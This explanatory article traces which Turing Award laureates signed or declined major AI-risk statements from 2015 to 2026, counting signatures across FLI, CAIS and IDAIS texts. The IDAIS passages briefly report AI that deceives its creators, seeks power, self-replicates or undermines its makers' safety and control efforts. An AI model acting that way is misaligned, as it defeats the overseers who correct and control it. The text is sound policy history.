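# Which Turing Award winners signed or declined the main statements on AI risk

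## Who counts as a signatory, and which laureates signed the statements of 2015 and 2017?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has given the A.M. Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, since 1966 for technical contributions of lasting importance. A Turing laureate is anyone who has won it. The prize money rose to $250,000 in 2007 and $1 million in 2014, according to *Turing Award*, a page on the University of St Andrews' MacTutor site. Since 2015, researchers and campaign groups have published a series of statements on the risks of AI, and press reports often cite the Turing laureates among the signatories.

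Wikipedia's *Turing Award* gives a total of 81 laureates as of 2026, including that year's two new winners. Counting back through the yearly awards gives 61 in January 2015, 62 in July 2015 and 64 in January 2017, the months in which the three earliest statements came out. All these totals include laureates who have died, such as Alan Perlis, the first winner, who died in 1990. Fewer laureates could therefore have signed each statement, and fewer than 81 are alive today.

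ACM usually announces a Turing Award in the spring after the year it is named for. IBM's press release of 18 March 2026, *Bennett Receives A.M. Turing Award, Computing’s Highest Honor* (2026), concerns the 2025 award, which the IBM scientist Charles Bennett shares with Gilles Brassard of the Université de Montréal. The two awards that matter most for the early statements were also announced the following spring. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and ACM announced it on 27 March 2019. Wikipedia lists Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who developed reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), as the 2024 winners, and ACM announced their award on 5 March 2025. Readers of a letter signed in February 2019 therefore could not have known that a signatory was a 2018 laureate.

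The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, organised or hosted all three early statements. Its co-founders include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its stated aim is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks.

### How to count a signature

A signatory is a laureate at signing if ACM had announced their Turing Award before they signed, and a later laureate if ACM announced it afterwards. A newspaper that now says "Turing Award winners" signed an old letter may be accurate but still mislead readers if those signatories were later laureates, because the award gave the letter no weight when it came out.

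It can be hard to tell when someone signed. FLI's lists give names and affiliations but no signing dates, and FLI kept accepting signatures on the weapons letter and the Asilomar Principles long after their release. An old copy of a list is often the best evidence of who had signed by a given date.

FLI displays a selection of prominent names under each statement, the featured list, and keeps the full list on a separate page. A count from the featured list is a minimum and can be far below the true number. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons, circulated the July 2015 letter with 14 "notable signatories" out of 20,171. None of those 14 was a future Turing laureate, but FLI's own, longer selection included four.

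A missing name counts as a public refusal only if the laureate said publicly that they did not or would not sign. Without such a statement, and with no known reason, it is only an absence, because the laureate may have objected to the text or may never have seen it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, a news report on a 2023 statement, noted that LeCun was not a signatory. That report alone would establish only an absence, and each of LeCun's later refusals has to rest on his own words.

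On the signatories page of its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains how it checks that signatures are genuine. Every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of FLI's data vetting team. Some signatures also count as "verified", which means that FLI has either been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public online statement by the person that they signed. FLI uses identical wording for the research priorities letter of January 2015.

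The basic check shows that someone with a working email address submitted the name and that a reviewer saw nothing wrong with it, which falls well short of proving identity. On the Asilomar page, FLI invites people to write in if their signature was posted in error. Its explanation of the check includes no history, so FLI may have worked differently in early 2015. This is a minor concern for LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, because their names have been on prominent lists for years and they had ample opportunity to object. It matters more for a single name deep in a list of thousands.

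Applying these rules to the 2015 and 2017 statements gives the following results. "Not confirmed" means that no evidence of a signature was found. It does not imply that the laureate refused to sign.

| Name | Award year | Research priorities letter (January 2015) | Autonomous weapons letter (July 2015) | Asilomar Principles (January 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2018 | signed | signed | signed |
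| Yoshua Bengio | 2018 | signed | signed | signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2018 | signed | signed | not confirmed |
| Richard Sutton | 2024 | not confirmed | signed | not confirmed |
| Andrew Barto | 2024 | not confirmed | not confirmed | not confirmed |
| Donald Knuth | 1974 | not confirmed | not confirmed | probably signed |

### The research priorities letter, January 2015

FLI's page for this letter is dated 28 October 2015, but the letter came out months earlier. Galef (2015) announced it on FLI's site on 11 January, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, with links to coverage by the BBC, CNBC and eleven other outlets.

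The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The signers observed that AI had made steady progress in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and other tasks, and that each improvement now attracted more money because even small gains were commercially valuable. They expected the effects on society to grow. An attached document set out research directions ranging from economics, law and philosophy to computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as specified).

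LeCun, Hinton and Bengio appear consecutively on the featured list. LeCun then headed Facebook's AI laboratory, Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, and Bengio was at the Université de Montréal. Their Turing Award was announced more than four years later. Neither Sutton nor Barto is among the featured names.

These signatures are weak evidence of alarm about AI. The letter contains no request to slow down or stop anything, and no mention of extinction or of losing control of AI. It refers to the downside as "potential pitfalls" and says the benefits could include the eradication of disease and poverty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, is on the same featured list as LeCun, who has long thought such fears misplaced. Both could sign because signing meant endorsing a research programme, not a view of how large the danger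 was. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

### The autonomous weapons letter, July 2015

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) made a much stronger demand on a much narrower subject, calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". An armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet preset criteria would qualify, but cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones would not, because people make their targeting decisions.

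The signers argued for a ban because they believed such weapons were years away, not decades. Replacing soldiers with machines, they argued, would reduce casualties for the side that owns the machines and so lower the threshold for going to war. If any major military power pressed ahead, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no costly or scarce raw materials, so they would become cheap and common and would soon reach black markets, terrorists and dictators. The signers compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They also worried that AI weapons would provoke a public backlash against the whole field.

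Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported on 29 July that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed. FLI later put the total number of signatories at 34,378.

The evidence that the laureates signed comes from reprints made as the number of signatures grew. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reproduces the list at 15,178 signatures and includes LeCun and Hinton. Its excerpt of the researchers' names ends right after Hinton, so the absence of Bengio and Sutton doesn't show that they hadn't signed. *Slaughterbots*, an article in the environmental magazine Ecohustler about a campaign video, has a fuller list, from when 3,462 researchers and 18,909 others had signed. It includes LeCun, Hinton,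 Bengio and Richard S. Sutton of the University of Alberta, whose listed credential is his reinforcement learning textbook. The video dates from November 2017 and the article calls the campaign new, so all four signed well before any of them received the Turing Award.

The evidence that Sutton signed is thus a single reprint, on a site with no special standing in the matter. There is still good reason to trust it, because it reproduces FLI's page down to the contact addresses and Sutton took the same position elsewhere under his own name. *#BanKillerAI*, a letter by Kerr, Bengio, Hinton, Sutton and one other author, urged Canada's prime minister to take a leading position against autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

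Bengio and Hinton also signed a follow-up, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), Bengio as a founder of Element AI and Hinton as the founder of DNNResearch. In it, founders of AI and robotics companies asked governments to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, but did not use the word "ban".

All these texts concern the danger of people killing other people with machines that work as intended. Someone can want a treaty against that and still think it absurd that AI might one day escape human control. The weapons letter is therefore good evidence of what four people who later won the award thought about arms policy in the 2010s, but poor evidence of their views on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

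### The Asilomar Principles, January 2017

The third of the early statements from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did mention superintelligence by name. In January 2017, FLI held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. LeCun spoke there in a session on whether and how people would create human-level AI, and FLI's programme lists both him and Bengio on the panel that followed.

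The principles came out of that meeting. Small groups discussed a draft and proposed changes, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and the organisers then surveyed everyone present about each version. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. On 31 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2017) was already describing them as a major outcome of the conference. FLI's page is dated August, which again is not the release date.

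Most of the document concerns matters on which few AI researchers would fight: research funding, privacy, responsibility, shared prosperity. Principle 18 repeats the gist of the weapons letter in milder form, as a wish to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The last five come under the heading "Longer-term Issues", and three of them bear directly on the later disputes among the laureates. The wording is that of Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

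- Principle 21 is about risks. Those from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks, must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts" in proportion to their expected impact.
- Principle 22 covers systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. They "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".
- Principle 23 begins: "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". It adds that the benefit should go to all humanity and not to one state or organisation.

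LeCun and Bengio, who again were not yet laureates, are both on the list of signatories. No signature by Hinton, Sutton or Barto can be confirmed. This is a little surprising for Hinton, who signed twice in 2015, but no reason is known, and it counts as an absence under the counting rules.

LeCun endorsed the principles and later publicly refused stronger statements, but he did not necessarily change his mind. Principle 21 calls for effort in proportion to a risk's "expected impact", so a person who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero can accept it and infer that little effort is due. Principle 22 applies only to a kind of system that a signer may think will never exist. Principle 23 sets a condition on whom superintelligence should serve but does not address whether anyone should build it, and its phrasing rather assumes that somebody may.

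Still, in 2017 LeCun was willing to sign a document that treated existential risk from AI as a proper subject for planning. Principle 19 warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", and Principle 20 holds that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth. LeCun may have cared more about some principles than others, since a signature covered all 23 and the 90% threshold left room for dissent on any single one.

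### Did any signatory already hold the award?

As far as anyone can show, nobody who already held the Turing Award signed either of the two letters of 2015, and neither letter's list of featured signatories includes such a laureate. Several founders of AI research had won the award by then and were still alive, including Marvin Minsky (1969), Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy (both 1994) and Judea Pearl (2011). An organiser would have had every reason to feature them, so their absence makes it less likely that they signed. It does not rule it out, because the full lists, with more than 45,000 signatures between the two letters, remain unchecked for these and the other laureates of the day.

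The Asilomar Principles have one probable laureate signatory, Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who won the 1974 award for his work on the analysis of algorithms and the design of programming languages. The list of signatories describes him as "Professor Emeritus of The Art of Computer Programming". This is his real title, though it could be mistaken for a prank because *The Art of Computer Programming* is also the title of his best-known series of books. *Donald Ervin Knuth*, a member profile from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, has the same wording.

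The match makes a namesake very unlikely and a careless hoax somewhat less likely, though anyone who admired the books could have copied the title. Confirmation from Knuth, or from FLI under its stricter "verified" standard, would settle whether the entry is genuine. Knuth had held the award for more than four decades when the principles appeared, so if the entry is genuine, he was already a laureate when he signed and is the only one so far identified on any of the three early statements.

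## Which laureates signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023?

By the spring of 2023, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had held the Turing Award for four years, so a new statement on AI risk could cite the award on the day it was published. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4 in March. The pause letter, which demanded action, came out soon after GPT-4. The extinction statement, a single sentence about priorities, followed about two months later.

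### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked lawmakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

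The signers of the pause letter said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. They quoted Asilomar Principle 20, on the profound change advanced AI could bring, and said nobody was planning for it with matching care. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and job losses to "loss of control of our civilization", but did not use the word "extinction".

The letter is dated 22 March but became public a week later. Time's report, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), is timestamped 29 March. An embargo probably explains the gap, since the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) mentions one that somebody broke on social media. The letter had about 1,100 signatures when the press first reported it, 27,565 by 5 May and 31,810 in an August 2026 copy of the institute's page.

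Bengio certainly signed the pause letter. FLI lists him first, as "Turing Prize winner", and he joined its representatives at a press conference after the release. FLI's staff consulted him and Stuart Russell while writing the letter, whereas most signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) identified Bengio as a Turing Award winner in its report of 29 March, and a reader of such coverage would have counted one laureate among the signatories.

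Barto also signed the pause letter. The 5 May PDF edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists him among about a hundred featured signatories, as a professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He received the Turing Award two years later.

The evidence that Joseph Sifakis signed the pause letter is weaker. Sifakis shared the 2007 award for model checking, a method of automatically verifying that a hardware or software design behaves as specified. The only known evidence of his signature is a blog post, *List of Signatories in the Letter*, which reproduces about 1,340 names from the letter's first days. Entry 63 lists Sifakis with his Grenoble laboratory, Verimag, and the words "Turing Award 2007". The blogger evidently copied a real list, because many entries match FLI's PDF word for word, including the misspelling "Assitant professor".

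However, FLI's PDF omits Sifakis, although its featured list includes several assistant professors and a Turing laureate would have been an obvious choice. FLI may have been unable to verify his signature, since pranksters had put false names on the early list, or it may have overlooked him. The PDF also omits the signatories at entries 65 and 66 of the blog copy, a member of the Nobel physics committee and a Wolf Prize winner. The blog copy has errors too. It repeats some people, and one entry attaches the credentials of Timothy Wirth, a former US senator, to someone else's name.

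Sifakis is listed on both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and both entries include the words "Turing Award 2007", which suggests that the same person filled in both forms. He probably signed the pause letter, but nothing from FLI confirms it.

No other laureate, including Hinton, appears on the blog copy or FLI's featured list. The Wirth on the blog copy is the senator, not Niklaus Wirth, who won the 1984 award. More than 30,000 later signatures remain unchecked.

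### The extinction statement, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its statement on 30 May. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The full statement is that one 22-word sentence, with no deadline, proposed policy or addressee.

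More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, and CAIS had checked each signatory by email or through personal contact. CAIS counted "Three Turing Award winners" among them: Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who shared the 2015 award for public-key cryptography. All three were laureates when they signed. The press release also named Barto, but as an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

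Sifakis is now on the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but he almost certainly joined it after the statement's release. In the earliest surviving copy of the list, a mirror of an Internet Archive capture from the afternoon of 31 May 2023, Peter Norvig comes immediately before Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In an October 2024 copy, Sifakis appears between them.

CAIS also inserted other late signatories high on the list. Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu now come between two computer scientists who were listed next to each other on 31 May. The press release also suggests that the laureate signed late, because CAIS was counting Turing laureates and is unlikely to have missed one who put the award in his own entry.

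The exact date of his signature is unknown. The mirrored list ends in a "Show More" button, so his name could conceivably have been further down. He could also have submitted his signature by 30 May and waited for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) to process it. CAIS warned of a possible short delay before new names appeared on the signing form, which is shown in a 2024 printout of its *Statement on AI Risk*. There is little doubt that he signed, since his name was still there in a January 2026 copy of the statement.

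### Counting the laureates

So how many Turing laureates signed each statement? The answer depends on which list one consults and on whether later laureates count.

| Statement | List consulted | Who counts | Laureates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | FLI's featured list | laureates at signing | Bengio | 1 |
| Pause letter | featured list and blog copy | laureates at signing | Bengio, Sifakis (probable) | 2 |
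| Pause letter | FLI's featured list | anyone who has since won | Bengio, Barto | 2 |
| Pause letter | featured list and blog copy | anyone who has since won | Bengio, Sifakis (probable), Barto | 3 |
| Extinction statement | list at release | laureates at signing | Hinton, Bengio, Hellman | 3 |
| Extinction statement | current list | laureates at signing | Hinton, Bengio, Hellman, Sifakis | 4 |
| Extinction statement | list at release | anyone who has since won | Hinton, Bengio, Hellman, Barto | 4 |
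| Extinction statement | current list | anyone who has since won | Hinton, Bengio, Hellman, Sifakis, Barto | 5 |

A count of the laureates who signed is of little use without names, because the same total can refer to different people. "Two" for the pause letter could mean Bengio and Sifakis or Bengio and Barto, and "four" for the extinction statement is ambiguous in the same way.

Counting only people who already held the Turing Award when they signed, the pause letter has one certain laureate and one probable one. The extinction statement had three on the day newspapers covered it and now has four. The fourth, Sifakis, signed late, but he had held the award for about fifteen years by then. Barto signed the statement before he received the award, and including him brings the total to five as of 2026.

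CAIS lists Hinton, Bengio and Barto under "AI Scientists", and Hellman and Sifakis under "Other Notable Figures". By that classification, only two of the four who were already laureates when they signed were AI researchers. Hellman's expertise in cryptography and Sifakis's in verification are relevant to parts of the problem, but they don't make either man an authority on how likely AI is to cause extinction.

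### The reasons they gave

Soon after the pause letter came out, Bengio explained why he had signed it in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Machines could now pass for people in conversation, and he feared that someone would exploit this for political ends. ChatGPT had also increased commercial competition, and he thought companies might rush ahead and abandon the transparency and open science of the previous decade.

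Much of his case was about democracy. More powerful AI could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries, which he considered a danger to self-government, global security and even markets, which need competition. He wanted regulation like that for drugs, aircraft and chemicals, and eventually an international treaty. He also wanted public money for AI in areas that business neglects, such as health research and climate change.

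Bengio wrote that it was "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and the letter did not claim this. He thought the more likely danger was that people with bad intentions, or people who did not understand what they were doing, would use such tools and their successors. He distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk and "long-termism", the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. He argued that distant risks are uncertain and should not distract from harm to people alive today. But he accepted that someone might soon build autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals.

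Bengio told the press conference that the six-month pause was too short for society to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. In his own post he called the hope of persuading the technology giants "slim". He saw the letter mainly as a way to alert the public and start a debate.

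Two months after signing the pause letter, Bengio signed the CAIS statement on extinction risk. This changed his emphasis but did not contradict his earlier position. In his post on the pause letter, he had argued for weighing every risk by its size and probability, and under that rule extinction can take priority even at modest odds. The day after the CAIS release, Fortune (2023) reported that he had told the BBC he felt "lost" over the direction AI was taking. The same article described all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award as urging the industry to slow down, although LeCun had signed neither text.

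Less is known about why Hinton signed. He was among the first people to see the CAIS statement, according to the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). He had left Google earlier that month, saying that he wanted to speak more freely about the harms AI might do. That explains why he was speaking out and is consistent with his signing, but no account from May 2023 has come to light of why he agreed with this particular sentence.

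Hellman, Sifakis and Barto are not known to have given a reason that year for signing. Hellman has campaigned for decades to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so the CAIS sentence's comparison with nuclear war may have appealed to him, but that is a guess. Their signatures show that they accepted the text, but not how likely they thought extinction was or what they wanted anyone to do about it.

For the same reason, the rest of the press release is poor evidence of what the laureates believed. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, called for global action and an effort on the scale of the one to prevent nuclear war, but the signatories signed only the 22-word statement.

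### Why the two texts drew different names

Every laureate known to have signed the pause letter also signed the extinction statement. Hinton and Hellman signed only the extinction statement. The contrast is much sharper among the people who ran the AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, but none is on FLI's featured list of pause letter signatories. That list includes three DeepMind researchers. CAIS's extinction statement had 38 signatories from DeepMind on the first day, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023).

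The most obvious explanation is that the pause letter asked more of its signatories than the CAIS statement did. By signing the letter, Altman would have been asking his own company, OpenAI, to stop its main work at once. FLI had even quoted OpenAI's statement that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training, and answered, "That point is now." The CAIS statement made no such demand, so a company head could sign it and still start a larger training run the same day.

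CAIS deliberately kept the sentence short. Hendrycks told Roose that it should unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their fears only in private. CAIS wanted each of them to see how many others felt the same way. In a later newsletter, CAIS described its statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk and FLI's letter as a call for a specific policy within a set time.

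The pause letter demanded more action than the CAIS statement but required less agreement about the ultimate danger. A person worried mainly about disinformation could sign it, as Bengio's own explanation shows, and FLI told readers who thought human-level AI was hype that this was "OK". Signing the CAIS statement means agreeing that the risk of extinction is large enough to deserve attention, but signatories can hold almost any view on policy.

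FLI and CAIS also gathered signatures differently. FLI published its letter with a form that anyone could fill in, while CAIS first approached a few eminent researchers and then the companies, so it could use Hinton's name to recruit others. Opinion was also changing quickly that spring, and Hinton left Google between the two releases. Some of the people who signed the CAIS statement in May might also have signed a pause letter if it had been released then.

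## Which laureates signed the IDAIS statements, the Science paper and the superintelligence statement?

Until the autumn of 2023, every laureate known to have signed a major statement on AI risk worked in North America or Europe. Andrew Yao was the first from China to sign one. He is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and won the 2000 Turing Award for work on the theory of computation. In October 2023 Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

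At each dialogue, Chinese and Western scientists meet for a few days and agree on a joint statement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series with the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and helped bring about several nuclear arms treaties. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so Noema is not a neutral source.

### The five IDAIS statements

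| Dialogue | Date | Main demand | Laureates who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England (IDAIS-Oxford) | October 2023 | coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance | Bengio, Yao |
| Beijing | March 2024 | red lines for AI development | Bengio, Hinton, Yao |
| Venice | September 2024 | cooperation on AI safety as a "global public good" | Bengio, Hinton, Yao |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | safety assurance from developers, and red lines that others can verify | Bengio, Hinton, Yao |
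| London | April 2026 | joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Bengio, Yao (Hinton not confirmed) |

All three men already held the award when they signed. The names for the first four dialogues come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, an unofficial copy of the organisers' website. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists the same laureates for Ditchley Park, Beijing and Venice.

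The organisers date the Ditchley Park dialogue 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The scientists had met earlier. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, dates the statement 18–20 October. It credits the same 19 people as the organisers' list, which does not include Hinton.

The signers wanted to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development" (work on the most advanced systems) from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes a remark from each laureate. Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems, which would put the burden of proof on companies. Yao said only that people should work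 together globally to ensure the safe progress of AI, which almost nobody could object to.

The Beijing statement of March 2024 was much more specific. According to IDAIS, the signers wanted to prohibit the development of AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

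The first red line is a little softer than that summary. No system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. A company could therefore still use AI to help build its successor, as long as people approved and took part.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed alongside the laureates. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this may have been politeness to eminent guests.

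The IDAIS statement from Venice, issued in September 2024, called on governments to set up agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, developers to give stronger guarantees that their systems are safe, and funders to pay for research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and states claim. Fortune (2024) named Bengio, Hinton and Yao as the three Turing Award winners behind the statement. The organisers' account of the meeting mentions only Bengio and Yao, so Hinton may have signed without travelling to Venice.

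Hinton and Yao attended the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025. The organisers' description of the event does not mention Bengio, but he is third on their list of signatories, after Hinton and Yao, and very likely signed remotely. FAR.AI's page does not mark any of the three as a Shanghai signatory. The page probably hasn't been fully updated, because it omits the mark even for Hinton and Yao, whom it describes as taking part.

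Unlike the earlier statements, the Shanghai statement rests on a claim about existing technology. Its signers say that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". Critics can check that claim against experiments, which they could not do with a forecast of extinction. The signers call for mandatory safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, an international body to coordinate standards for red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design.

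**London.** The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Bengio among the signers and does not mention Hinton. This is weak evidence that he didn't sign, because the organisers also left him out of their account of Venice, where he did sign.

This time the scientists wrote mainly about people misusing AI. They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year", and expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), whose title names Bengio, Yao and Zhang.

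They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

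It is hard to tell how much influence these statements have had. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says many governments, including China's, have used them as a reference in making policy. But Zhang helped found the dialogues and gives no example of a rule that came from them.

### The Science paper, May 2024

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal Science published on 20 May 2024, also lists Bengio, Hinton and Yao as the first three of its 25 authors. None of the other 22 has won the Turing Award. The paper covers large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. It argues that safety research and regulation lag far behind the technology.

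The *Science* paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also calls for governments to have expert institutions that can act quickly, and to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems or halt it if worrying abilities appear. Until such rules are law, it says, companies should make "if-then" commitments, stating in advance which safety measures they will take if a system turns out to have a specified dangerous capability.

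The paper first appeared in October 2023 as a preprint titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Hinton was already a co-author, so his absence from the Ditchley Park statement that month doesn't suggest he disagreed with it. Both versions include the demand for a third of research budgets. For the journal, the authors added the word "extreme" to the title and expanded the section on governance. In particular, they proposed that developers make "safety cases", structured arguments backed by evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this.

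Co-authoring a paper is a stronger commitment than signing a statement. Leading journals expect every author to approve the final manuscript and answer for it afterwards, and nobody can quietly leave the author list after publication. The Science paper also contains far more to agree to than the one-sentence extinction statement, including a spending figure, a set of government powers and an account of how people might lose control of AI.

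A text with 25 authors is a compromise. Each of them may have preferred a different figure or a weaker licensing rule, and the order of the names doesn't show who wrote which passage. The paper is good evidence that the three laureates thought the overall plan sensible, but weaker evidence that any one of them would defend every line.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

FLI released its superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two conditions hold:

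1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

The statement's introductory paragraph defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but FLI's press release uses a looser definition that requires only "most." A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, so it matters which definition a signer had in mind. The stricter definition is the better guide because it is on the page that people signed.

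More than 15,000 people had signed the superintelligence statement by the evening of the first day. The total had reached almost 65,000 when the Future of Life Institute sent out its next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The highest count found is 134,015, on a 2026 copy of the institute's page of open letters. At least 5,000 of these signatures probably came from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō, since an earlier total of 71,390 included that many from it.

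At least three laureates signed the superintelligence statement. FLI's newsletter lists Bengio, Hinton and Yao among the signatories, and all three had won the award before they signed. Signatures by Sifakis, Hellman and Barto are unconfirmed. FLI's announcements don't mention them, but those announcements name only a few dozen people, and the full list has not been checked for these three or for other laureates.

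Bengio is the only laureate known to have explained his signature at the launch. His comment is in the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI's site dates March 2026 although it was written for the October launch. He said that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years" and might help solve major global problems. He argued that before anyone advances to superintelligence, scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bengio also wanted the public to have a much stronger say.

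His two requirements closely match the statement's two conditions. He also wrote of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies that he would accept it if both conditions were met. The release has no comment from Hinton or Yao, and neither is known to have published a separate explanation for signing.

Russell, who signed the superintelligence statement, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said of superintelligence that "experts want to ban it". Each description is partly right, because the statement asks for a prohibition, but a conditional one. It doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, who would judge whether scientists agree, or how to measure public support.

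The superintelligence statement applied to something nobody had yet built, so, unlike the pause letter, it did not call for an immediate halt to training. A scientist could sign it in October 2025 and still be content for companies to keep training their current models.

That may help explain why Hinton signed this statement and not, as far as is known, the pause letter. His views had also changed in the meantime. He, Bengio and Yao had already called for prohibitions on developing certain kinds of AI when they signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, so the superintelligence statement was less of a departure for them than the press coverage might suggest.

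### What Yao's signature adds

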